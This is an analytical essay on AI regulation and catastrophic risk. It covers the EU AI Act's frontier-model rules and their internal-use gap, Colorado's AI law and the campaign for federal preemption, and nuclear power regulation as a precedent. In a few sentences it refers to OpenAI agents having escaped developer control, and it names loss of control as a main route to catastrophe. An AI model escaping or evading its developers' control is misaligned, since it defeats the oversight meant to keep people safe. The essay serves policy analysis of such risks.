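The AI Act is a much larger law. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 as product safety regulation, with stricter rules for riskier uses. Smuha describes the Act's categories in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. The table also includes the rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

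| Category | Examples | Main requirement | Bearing on catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring | A ban | Little or none |
| High risk | AI for hiring, marking exams or assessing credit | Risk management, documentation and human oversight | Little or none |
| Transparency | Chatbots, AI-generated pictures | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Slight |
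| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Almost nothing | None |
| General-purpose models | The models behind most chatbots | Technical documentation, a summary of training data and a copyright policy | Slight |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier models | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Direct |

The Commission's original proposal barely considered models with thousands of possible uses. National governments began to add provisions on them in 2022, and the success of ChatGPT that winter made the gap obvious. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for specific duties on developers of such models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that November, partly to protect their own AI companies, but negotiators agreed on the final version the next month.

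A model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this threshold is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day, which only a handful of companies were making. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher.

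This test is crude, but European officials can correct its mistakes in both directions. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Kimi K2 Thinking, the efficient Chinese model that would have escaped California's threshold, probably used too little compute to meet Europe's as well. The Commission could still place it in the systemic-risk category, whereas California's officials can only ask the legislature to change the threshold.

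Developers in the top category must tell the Commission when they are developing such a model and take steps to make it safe and secure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that this includes open-source developers, who may be exempt from some of the paperwork for ordinary models. The extra duties include adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave (INNOQ's *General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Models*). Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter requires them to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The first two are the main ways people expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and cyberattacks could well contribute to one.

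### What the EU postponed

The rules take effect in stages. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and most transparency rules |
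| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside products that the EU already regulates (originally August 2027) |

The two postponements come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the high-risk rules would have applied. Legislators said the burden was "heavier than expected" because the technical standards companies needed were late and national governments had been slow to set up the bodies to check compliance. They also softened a duty to make sure staff understand AI.

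As National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) argues, the Omnibus is not a broad pause in regulation. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* finds that it rolled back nothing already in force and added two prohibitions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the postponement didn't affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

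This was a fortunate outcome for someone worried mainly about catastrophe. Software that sorts job applications will not overpower humanity, so postponing the rules for it barely reduced safety, and the rules for frontier models stayed on schedule. Colorado's legislators also postponed a law on high-risk uses, but the state had no equivalent rules for frontier models.

### What the frontier rules can and can't do

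The general-purpose duties carried no penalties for their first year. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and access to a model for testing, and it can order a model off the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million, far more than SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation.

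Defenders of the Act can fairly say that these are the strongest legal powers over frontier models in any democracy. If outside testing caught one dangerous fault and lowered catastrophic AI risk by 0.1 percentage points, that would match the benefit of a month of frontier delay at the illustrative rate used earlier, without giving China time to catch up.

But the powers have a large gap. Under a recital (an explanatory paragraph) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the rules do not apply to research and development on a model before the developer puts it into service or on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* gives the same reading. The law arguably covers a model that a company has put to work internally, unless the company built and uses it only for scientific research. A developer using a model to design its successor would probably claim that exception,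 and the Commission might have to go to court to find out whether it applied.

The gap matters because a developer can lose control of a model it has never sold, as OpenAI's escaped agents showed. The Commission's most powerful threat is to close the European market, but that would do less to deter a company that keeps its best model for its own researchers. The threat would still have some force because companies need income from Europe, but a developer that thought it was months away from superintelligence might give up that income.

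Enforcement also needs people who understand the models. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and in a report cited by Lawfare, the research group Pour Demain found its planned staff and budget inadequate. The group recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even that would be small next to the companies' own staff, and 2030 is late for anyone who expects dangerous systems sooner.

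### Late arrivals in Europe

Critics often say that regulation makes Europeans wait for new AI products. There are clear examples.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
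| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

The AI Act's general-purpose rules can't have applied to any of these launches, because they took effect in August 2025. Google had delayed Bard after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information, and Apple blamed a competition law. Companies can still react to rules they expect. In 2024 Meta refused to offer European customers models that understand pictures, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. But companies have an interest in blaming regulators for delays that may have other causes, such as too few translators or too few chips to serve more customers.

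No developer is known to have delayed a frontier model worldwide because of the AI Act. A company that finds European rules troublesome can release its model in the United States first, and its researchers can start on the next model before the European release. A late European release could slow their work only by reducing the company's income.

Even a generous estimate of that effect is small. Suppose Europeans provide a fifth of a developer's revenue, and they get its new model three months late each year and pay nothing until it arrives. The developer loses 5% of its annual revenue. If every developer bought 5% fewer new chips as a result, the method used earlier for data centre bans gives a delay of about 18 days, or 9 days if compute accounts for half of AI progress. The true delay is more likely to be hours than days, because Europeans would keep paying for the older model and investors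 would cover much of the shortfall.

For most people who want AI to slow down, a delayed European release has drawbacks and no clear benefit. Europeans lose a useful tool for a few months, and they may be slower to realise how capable the models have become. Masley made this second objection to data centre bans that make AI harder to use.

Europe's strict testing rules could delay models worldwide if a developer ran a single set of safety tests for every market and refused to launch anywhere until they were complete. Like the testing rules in SB 1047, this would delay models at a useful moment, but probably not by much unless the law required considerably more testing than companies already do.

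### What small companies pay

Before proposing the Act, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that outside checks might add €3,000 to €7,500. At the top of both ranges, a company would spend about 8.5% of the system's value, an unwelcome expense but rarely a prohibitive one.

These estimates assumed that companies would have standards to follow. Without them, a small company has to pay lawyers to guess what "human oversight" means for its product, while a large company can spread the same legal costs over far more sales. According to the Omnibus, some of the Act's duties weighed particularly on smaller companies, and it extends several concessions for small companies to medium-sized ones. According to PPC Land, former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi has argued that the GDPR raised European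 firms' data costs by about 20% compared with American ones. If he is right, the AI Act added costs for firms that were already at a disadvantage.

Hardly any of this spending protects against catastrophe. The systemic-risk rules apply mostly to very rich companies, while the high-risk rules apply to thousands of businesses that will never train a frontier model. Defenders of the high-risk rules reasonably answer that these exist to protect people from unfair decisions about jobs, loans and schooling, and the rules may be worth their cost for that reason. A safety group could support them for that reason too, but it shouldn't count them as progress on catastrophic AI risk.

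### Could the frontier rules have passed alone?

For someone worried about catastrophe, the best defence of the Act is that its breadth helped the useful part, the rules on frontier models, to pass. When France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, European institutions had already spent more than two years on the Act and wanted to finish before the June 2024 elections. Blocking the frontier rules meant risking the whole law. If those rules had been in a separate bill, three of the EU's largest countries might well have killed it.

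Timing also supports this argument. The Act took about 40 months from proposal to entry into force. If the Commission had proposed a separate frontier law in January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and the process had taken as long, the law would have come into force around May 2026, and its duties would have applied perhaps a year later.

On the other hand, much of those 40 months was spent on the high-risk rules and the prohibitions, and a short law might have passed faster. The Omnibus took only eight months, although a law that relieves companies of burdens is easier to pass than one that adds them. The laws in California and New York show that rules for frontier developers can pass on their own, but those laws require less than Europe's.

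The broad law probably did help, then, though nobody can know how the negotiations would have gone without it. Its breadth also did some harm, because opponents of AI regulation now use the trouble with the high-risk rules as their favourite example of European excess. So far that backlash hasn't reached the frontier rules. The politicians and campaigners who wanted the frontier rules also got them with relatively little effort, because they could amend a bill that was likely to pass anyway and didn't have to start a campaign for rules on hiring software.

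## Colorado's AI Act and the campaign to override state laws

Colorado's 2024 AI law was similar to the rules for high-risk systems in Europe's AI Act. It never took effect, but opponents of state AI laws have cited it for more than two years. It is therefore a useful test of the claim that a bad rule can provoke a backlash whose harm outweighs the benefit of the delay.

### What Colorado required

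The law was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disadvantages people because of their race, sex, age, disability or a similar trait. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classed an AI system as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, an important decision about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. If a landlord used software to rank applicants for a flat, for example, both the landlord and the software's developer had duties.

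Legislators replaced the law in May 2026. The table compares the two versions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) is the source for the new version.

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk management programme and yearly impact assessment | Yes | No |
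| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
| Tell people that AI is helping to decide | Yes | Yes |
| Explain an unfavourable decision and let people correct their data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of an unfavourable decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Start date | February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Neither version was aimed at catastrophic AI risk. The 2024 law didn't mention weapons or loss of control, and it didn't restrict which models developers could train. A chatbot that answered questions didn't count as high-risk if its terms banned harmful content and nobody used it to help make one of the listed decisions.

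The 2024 law never took effect, so it did not delay frontier AI development. Even if it had taken effect, it would have cost employers, lenders and sellers of decision software far more than it cost frontier developers.

### The governor's reservations

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had started internet companies in the 1990s, signed the law on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". He objected that it regulated the results of AI use regardless of intent and created a "complex compliance regime". The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* quotes his fear that regulation "applied at the state level in a patchwork across the country" would hold back innovation and competition. He asked Congress to replace state rules with a federal approach.

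The bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had tried to avoid a patchwork of state laws. He and a Connecticut senator had written identical bills for other states or Congress to copy. After Connecticut's governor threatened to veto that state's bill, Rodriguez went ahead alone, although Polis's administration wanted a task force instead. The attorney general's office, by contrast, worried that the bill had too few safeguards.

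A month after Polis signed the law, he, Rodriguez and the attorney general promised in a joint letter to make it clearer, according to Colorado Politics (2025). In 2025 legislators couldn't agree on how to do that, so they postponed the law by about five months. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the suit. In April 2026 a federal court paused enforcement with the attorney general's agreement. The replacement bill passed 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, ComplianceHub.Wiki reports.

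The US Chamber of Commerce still wanted more time, and in October it asked the state not to require compliance until at least twelve months after publishing its final rules (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

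Colorado's legislators clearly turned against this law, but they remained interested in regulating AI. In 2026, the same year they weakened it, they passed another law on chatbot safety, and the Chamber's letter also objects to rules under that law. Someone worried about regulation fatigue can take some comfort from the new law's passage.

### The ten-year ban

In 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives made the first major attempt to override state AI laws by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's main budget bill. Few people noticed the moratorium until the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she hadn't known it was there when she voted yes.

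In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf describes the opposition that followed, which included Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders that they could not support taking away states' power to protect their citizens. Senator Ted Cruz, who backed the moratorium, negotiated a five-year version with some exemptions, but that deal collapsed after Bannon and others complained. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

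Preemption, meaning a federal override of state laws, came back in several forms.

| Date | Proposal | State laws at risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Nearly all AI regulation | Senate removed it |
| Late 2025 | Clause in the annual defence bill | AI laws in general | Congress again failed to agree |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Laws that officials consider "onerous" | Trump signed it |
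| March 2026 | White House framework | Laws on AI development, and others that impose "undue burdens" | Sent to Congress as a recommendation |
| June 2026 | Draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte | Many laws on AI development, for three years | Not passed |

### What the White House wrote about Colorado

The White House had drafted its order by 19 November 2025 but apparently held it back while Congress considered the defence bill (DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025)). Trump signed the final version on 11 December. In the Federal Register text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he complains that state regulation "creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". He singles out only one state law, Colorado's, and says its ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models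 to produce false results".

That is an exaggeration. The law required reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination and did not require anyone to falsify an output. But a lender whose accurate model rejected more applicants from one group might well have adjusted the results to avoid liability. Polis had already complained that the law applied regardless of intent.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. This one created a Justice Department team to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with onerous AI laws. It also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state ones. They published their recommendations in March as the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which warns of a "fragmented patchwork of state regulations" but doesn't mention Colorado.

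The framework would let states keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, their laws protecting children, and their power to decide where data centres go, so a county could still refuse one. But states could not regulate AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications." California would probably lose SB 53, its law on frontier developers' safety plans. Congress would create no new federal body to write AI rules.

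### Would the campaign have happened anyway?

Colorado's law gave opponents of state AI laws a good example. Soon after Polis signed it, R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* quoted his objections at length and called on Congress to act. Criticism from the Democrat who had signed the law was more useful to opponents than another complaint from a technology company. Nineteen months later, Trump also used Colorado as an example and repeated the word "patchwork".

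But the patchwork argument depends on there being many state laws, and Colorado's was only one of them. By late 2025 state legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills and passed scores of them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* (2025). Without Colorado's law, companies would have had almost as many rules to complain about. Well-designed laws also form a patchwork if they differ from state to state.

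The leaked November draft of the order is better evidence. Hashim reports in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* that it criticised California's SB 53 as well as Colorado's law. The draft called SB 53 burdensome and based on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. It also blamed both laws on people pursuing a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The drafters objected to SB 53 because it dealt with catastrophic risk, so a better Colorado law would not have satisfied them.

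The final order left out the attack on California and kept the one on Colorado, presumably because the drafters thought a law about discrimination would be easier to ridicule. If Colorado had never passed its law, they could still have used the paragraph about California's SB 53. The large AI companies had also fought SB 1047 in 2024, for reasons unrelated to discrimination. The campaign would almost certainly have happened without Colorado's law, though it might have been slightly less persuasive.

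If Colorado's law made a federal safety law even slightly less likely, it could be a net loss for someone who cares only about catastrophic AI risk, because it produced no delay to compensate. If the federal law would reduce risk by 2 percentage points, making it one percentage point less likely would lose 0.02 points of expected risk reduction. That is about the value of six days of frontier delay at the illustrative rate of 0.1 points a month. There is little sign so far of even that small an effect. Congress has repeatedly failed to pass preemption, and New York enacted its own frontier law, the RAISE Act, in the same month as Trump's order.

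People who wanted protection from biased software lost much more. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* points out that the replacement law exempts many of the industries likely to use such software and doesn't let individuals sue.

### Whom the industry attacked

In August 2025 Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, which are groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The industry's best-known target was a frontier safety advocate, Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. One of the super PACs, Leading the Future, spent heavily to defeat him in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York. If frontier safety laws were suffering for the faults of laws like Colorado's, one would expect the industry to have spent its money against the sponsors of those laws instead.

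Leicht, in *The Flood*, puts the spending on Bores's side at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, so the result shows little about what either side's money achieved. Leicht thinks the fight had a wider effect, and reports that party leaders have encouraged members of Congress to take no position on AI.

In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht offers an explanation for why Trump's allies in the technology industry targeted AI safety groups. These allies rely on the Republican Party, which also contains many people worried about jobs and children, and powerful Republican senators would turn on them if they attacked those worries. When Leicht was writing, no Republican senator was known mainly as an advocate of AI safety, so attacking safety groups carried little political risk.

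The exemptions in the White House framework fit this explanation. The White House spared laws protecting children and local control over land, which have defenders in both parties. Frontier safety laws seem to have been vulnerable because they had few allies in Washington, rather than because their allies were embarrassing.

### Leicht's trade

Given this weakness, Leicht proposed in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that safety advocates make a deal with their opponents in the industry. Congress would pass a federal law on frontier safety and, in return, override a fairly broad range of state AI laws. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, had proposed a version of this deal the week before.

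The argument is that as AI affects more people's lives, voters worry about jobs and children, and politicians write laws about those subjects. Leicht thinks most of these laws do nothing to reduce frontier risk. Safety groups might hope to add a useful clause to a child safety bill, such as one giving CAISI more money, but Leicht expects the bill's other supporters to give that clause up. He made a similar prediction about the data centre moratorium. A super PAC could also press supporters to drop the clause, even if the bill were too popular for it to stop.

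Leicht argued that the industry's influence would also shrink as AI became a bigger political issue, so both sides should settle before the midterms. Ball's version of the federal law would have done little more than copy SB 53. Leicht thought safety advocates should insist on more, such as light testing before release. In exchange, they would have to accept Congress overriding state laws on more subjects than the new federal law regulated.

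Someone who cares only about catastrophe loses nothing by giving up a law like Colorado's. The trade also avoids a weakness of most preemption proposals, which would remove state safety laws without replacing them. But Leicht wanted the early talks kept quiet. Some safety groups would voice mild "alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they wouldn't fight the deal. Child safety groups and unions would be right to feel betrayed if they found out, and they might not help again.

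### Why the coalition refused

Many safety groups made the opposite choice and stayed with the coalition that had defeated the moratorium. They had good reason to value the coalition, because they could not have won 99 Senate votes by themselves. A ten-year moratorium would probably have blocked SB 53, which became law less than three months after the vote.

The coalition's other members fought the moratorium partly because it threatened their own laws. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that when she heard of the moratorium, her first thought was that it would undo a child-protection law Texas had just passed. She then wrote an open letter urging the U.S. Senate to remove the moratorium. If states had passed only a few carefully designed frontier laws, people like Paxton would have had much less reason to get involved. On this view, keeping any state AI laws at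 all required accepting other groups' imperfect ones.

This argument is persuasive about the Texas law but less so about Colorado's. The objections Woolf reports concern children, jobs, religion and states' rights, not algorithmic discrimination. A safety group could also join Paxton in defending states' right to pass AI laws without endorsing every such law or campaigning for Colorado's.

Leicht accepts that the coalition was good at blocking preemption but complains that it can't agree on much else. His main example is the Trahan-Obernolte draft, which offered a federal version of the most ambitious state frontier laws and more money for CAISI in exchange for three years of preemption. Leicht says prominent safety groups rejected it forcefully. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to murders and school shootings, including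 one that ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. The advertisements left out the draft's safety provisions.

Leicht's account leaves out part of the objection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". That is a reasonable ground for rejecting a trade. The advertisements are harder to defend, because they could damage safety groups' credibility, as false claims about data centres and water could.

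### When a trade is worth seeking

A rough calculation can help compare the two strategies. Suppose state laws, including ones not yet passed, would reduce catastrophic AI risk by 0.2 percentage points, and preemption would eliminate that entire reduction. Suppose also that seeking a trade has a 10% chance of producing a federal safety law. But breaking up the coalition could let Congress pass preemption without a safety law.

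| Federal law's effect on risk | Expected gain from seeking the trade | Rise in the chance of preemption alone that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points lower | 0.01 points | 5 percentage points |
| 2 points lower | 0.18 points | 90 percentage points |

The figures are invented, but the rows differ enough to be informative. A trade that puts the coalition at risk is hardly worth pursuing for a weak federal law, but a strong one would justify a great deal of risk. Leicht was therefore right to ask for more than a copy of SB 53, and the safety groups could reasonably doubt that the June draft was strong enough.

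So far, waiting seems to have improved the terms. Leicht expected the chances of passing frontier laws to shrink after the midterms, and wrote that "neither warning shots nor movement-building will suffice". But the three frontier bills that followed the escape of OpenAI's agents and the Democrats' victory, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would not preempt stronger state laws. The advertisements may have influenced Trahan, but that summer's incidents and the election result are at least as likely to have done so.

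### Preemption after the elections

By early December 2026 Congress had still not overridden state AI laws, and the new Congress will be less willing to do so without getting something in return. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a presidential veto will produce "light-touch regulation".

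Divided government makes some version of Leicht's trade more likely. Democrats can block preemption and Trump can veto a safety law, so a bill that both sides accept may well combine some preemption with some safety rules. Safety groups would then have to decide which state laws to give up. California's new proposal to halt work on self-improving AI, for example, might be worth more than a weak federal standard.

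They could also propose a narrower exchange: Congress would override only state laws on frontier development and replace them with a stronger federal law. Paxton would keep her child safety law and Colorado would keep its rules on automated decisions, so the coalition would have less reason to object. The industry would get less from this than from the deal Leicht had in mind, and might refuse it.

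## Nuclear power: what decades of heavy regulation did

Most of the AI laws discussed so far are less than two years old, so nobody knows what several decades of heavy regulation would do to AI, and people look to nuclear power for evidence. Supporters of crude AI rules cite it as proof that regulators can hold back a powerful technology, while opponents cite it as a warning, because countries with fewer reactors burned more coal. Both arguments assume that regulation caused nuclear power's slowdown, but it was only part of the cause.

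### How the rules worked

Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated American nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then took over regulation. A utility needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, and opponents could contest both. The utility could start building before engineers had finished the design. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion but never opened commercially, because local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan.

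The rules tightened while plants were being built. In 1971 a federal court made regulators review each plant's environmental effects much more thoroughly. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a serious fire, which led to new fire rules. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Little radiation escaped, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission demanded far more proof that builders were following safe practices.

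A utility with a half-built plant might have to redo work it had already paid for. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1988 Energy Department account of designs that kept changing to meet new requirements, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale among workers as a result.

The most disputed rule requires plants to keep radiation exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable", or ALARA. A worker may legally receive 5 rem a year, about as much as 500 chest X-rays, but the plant must reduce doses below that limit wherever it reasonably can. The rule rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is completely safe. The model is hard to test at low doses because a few extra cases are difficult to detect when about a fifth of Americans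 die of solid cancers anyway.

It is hard to decide what counts as reasonable. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping ALARA, complaining that people had often applied such standards "without a reasonable stopping point". *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost. Suppose a shield would cut ten workers' doses by 0.1 rem each, or one person-rem in total. By that standard, the plant should buy the shield only if it costs $5,200 or less. The NRC says that companies' own spending benchmarks are generally much higher.

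Even so, the NRC expects its proposal to save the industry only about $9.5 million a year. If all of that went to the 94 or so reactors now operating, each would save about $100,000 a year. The estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC couldn't quantify, and builders of new, smaller reactors may gain more. But ALARA alone is unlikely to explain why plants went billions of dollars over budget.

### What made American reactors expensive

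Orders for reactors collapsed before Three Mile Island. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth fell to less than half that rate after the 1973 oil crisis. Utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had planned, and they cancelled coal-fired ones too.

Construction costs also rose steeply in the United States, but they rose much more slowly in many other countries, and in some places and periods they fell. These findings come from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which covers 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all reactors ever built. The paper compares "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to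 become more expensive.

In *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, Ted Nordhaus attributes the dramatic rise in American nuclear costs to what happened after Three Mile Island. About a third of the country's reactors were under construction at the time, and they suffered long delays and huge cost increases.

In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) accuse Lovering and her co-authors of choosing convenient data and ignoring problems with the French figures. They also object to the use of overnight costs, which leave out interest and so hide much of the cost of delay.

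The comparison between countries doesn't isolate the effect of regulation either. France had one state-owned utility that built the same few designs repeatedly, while dozens of American utilities ordered customised plants. An earlier study cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues found that standard designs lowered costs in both countries. The French advantage could therefore come as much from having a single customer as from a more accommodating regulator.

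Eash-Gates and colleagues found that, across 107 American plants, the cost of a plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. They also divided the cost of one standard type of plant into 61 items. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase in that plant's cost between 1976 and 1987.

To find the causes, they built a detailed model of the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. The building's cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017.

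| Cause | Approximate share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Safety inspections and procedures that interrupted work on site | 30% |
| Worse performance on site that safety rules didn't directly require | 40% |
| Research and development, including new designs | 30% |

Safety rules therefore directly caused about 30% of the cost increase, but this figure is uncertain. The construction costs in the model made up only 3–4% of a plant's total cost, and the researchers had to use judgement to divide slower work among the three causes. The 30% also leaves out indirect effects. The newer building has a much thicker steel shell, partly so that the reactor could cool itself in an emergency, but the study attributes this change to research. It classes low morale as worse performance, although according to the Energy Department's account, constantly changing rules caused some of it.

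Poor management also mattered. Workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for about three-quarters of their scheduled hours, mostly because of problems such as missing tools, crowded work areas and conflicting crew schedules. In a survey at six plants, workers attributed 27% of their unproductive time to shortages of materials and tools, and these shortages had little to do with safety rules.

High interest rates then made every delay more expensive. The table shows the cost of a plant on the day it opens if the builder spends $1 billion evenly over construction and pays interest on it.

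| Construction time | 6% interest | 12% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.20 billion | $1.43 billion |
| 12 years | $1.45 billion | $2.13 billion |

Doubling the construction time adds about $250 million at 6% interest, but about $700 million at 12%. American interest rates were exceptionally high around 1980, when the NRC was adding requirements after Three Mile Island. The same rules would have raised costs much less in the 1960s.

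No study measures how much of the slowdown regulation caused in total. A reasonable guess is that regulation caused between a third and two-thirds of the rise in costs, and that weak demand would have ended the boom in orders anyway. Nuclear power is therefore decent evidence that burdensome rules can slow an industry already in difficulty, but weaker evidence about AI, where demand exceeds supply.

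### What people burned instead

The harm from suppressing a technology depends heavily on what replaces it. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) used hourly records from power plants to estimate how those plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal-fired power and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. Air pollution from the extra coal killed an estimated 1,100 more people a year.

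In this working paper, Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the phase-out cost society about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from those deaths. The version published in 2022 gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion, so the death toll is also uncertain. But they still found that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

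Germany closed working reactors, whereas the United States mostly failed to build new ones, so the German figures don't directly apply to America. But the harm arose in the same way wherever a coal plant ran in place of a cancelled reactor. It was also easier to overlook than a well-known accident like Fukushima, since nobody could identify which Germans had died because a reactor closed.

If a rule delays a new AI model, people will mostly go on using older models and human labour. The harm is then the loss of whatever good the new model would have done, which could include saving lives. The rule makes catastrophe more likely only if what happens instead is more dangerous than releasing the new model. For example, strict rules for released models might lead a developer to keep its best model for internal use, where outside researchers can't study it.

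### Weapons and reactors abroad

Strict rules for reactors did not restrain nuclear weapons. The US stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, and the world total rose until 1986, when it reached about 70,000, eight years after American utilities last ordered a reactor. The NRC had no authority over weapons, so someone whose main fear was nuclear war gained nothing from the ALARA principle. The major reductions came later, with arms control agreements and the end of the Cold War.

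AI laws could leave a similar gap. The EU AI Act, for instance, exempts systems used only for military purposes. The gap would be narrower than it was for nuclear technology, because rules that slow AI companies would probably slow military AI too. But a government could exempt its suppliers as soon as it felt threatened.

American rules did not stop France, Japan and South Korea from building reactors, so the worldwide slowdown was much smaller than the American one. For AI, the worldwide slowdown is what matters, because a catastrophe that starts abroad could still kill Americans.

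### Easy to tighten, slow to loosen

The official dose limits don't fit the common claim that nuclear rules only ever get tighter. In its 1991 rules, the NRC declined to follow an international commission's recommendation to cut the limit for workers from 5 rem a year to an average of 2. In 2016 it abandoned a plan to update its radiation rules after most commenters doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

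Requirements tightened below those limits, where ALARA gave companies a vague duty to do more. A regulator must publish and publicly defend a new limit, but a duty to be reasonable can become stricter without any formal decision, as inspectors expect more and nervous companies spend more. AI laws that require "reasonable care" could change in the same way.

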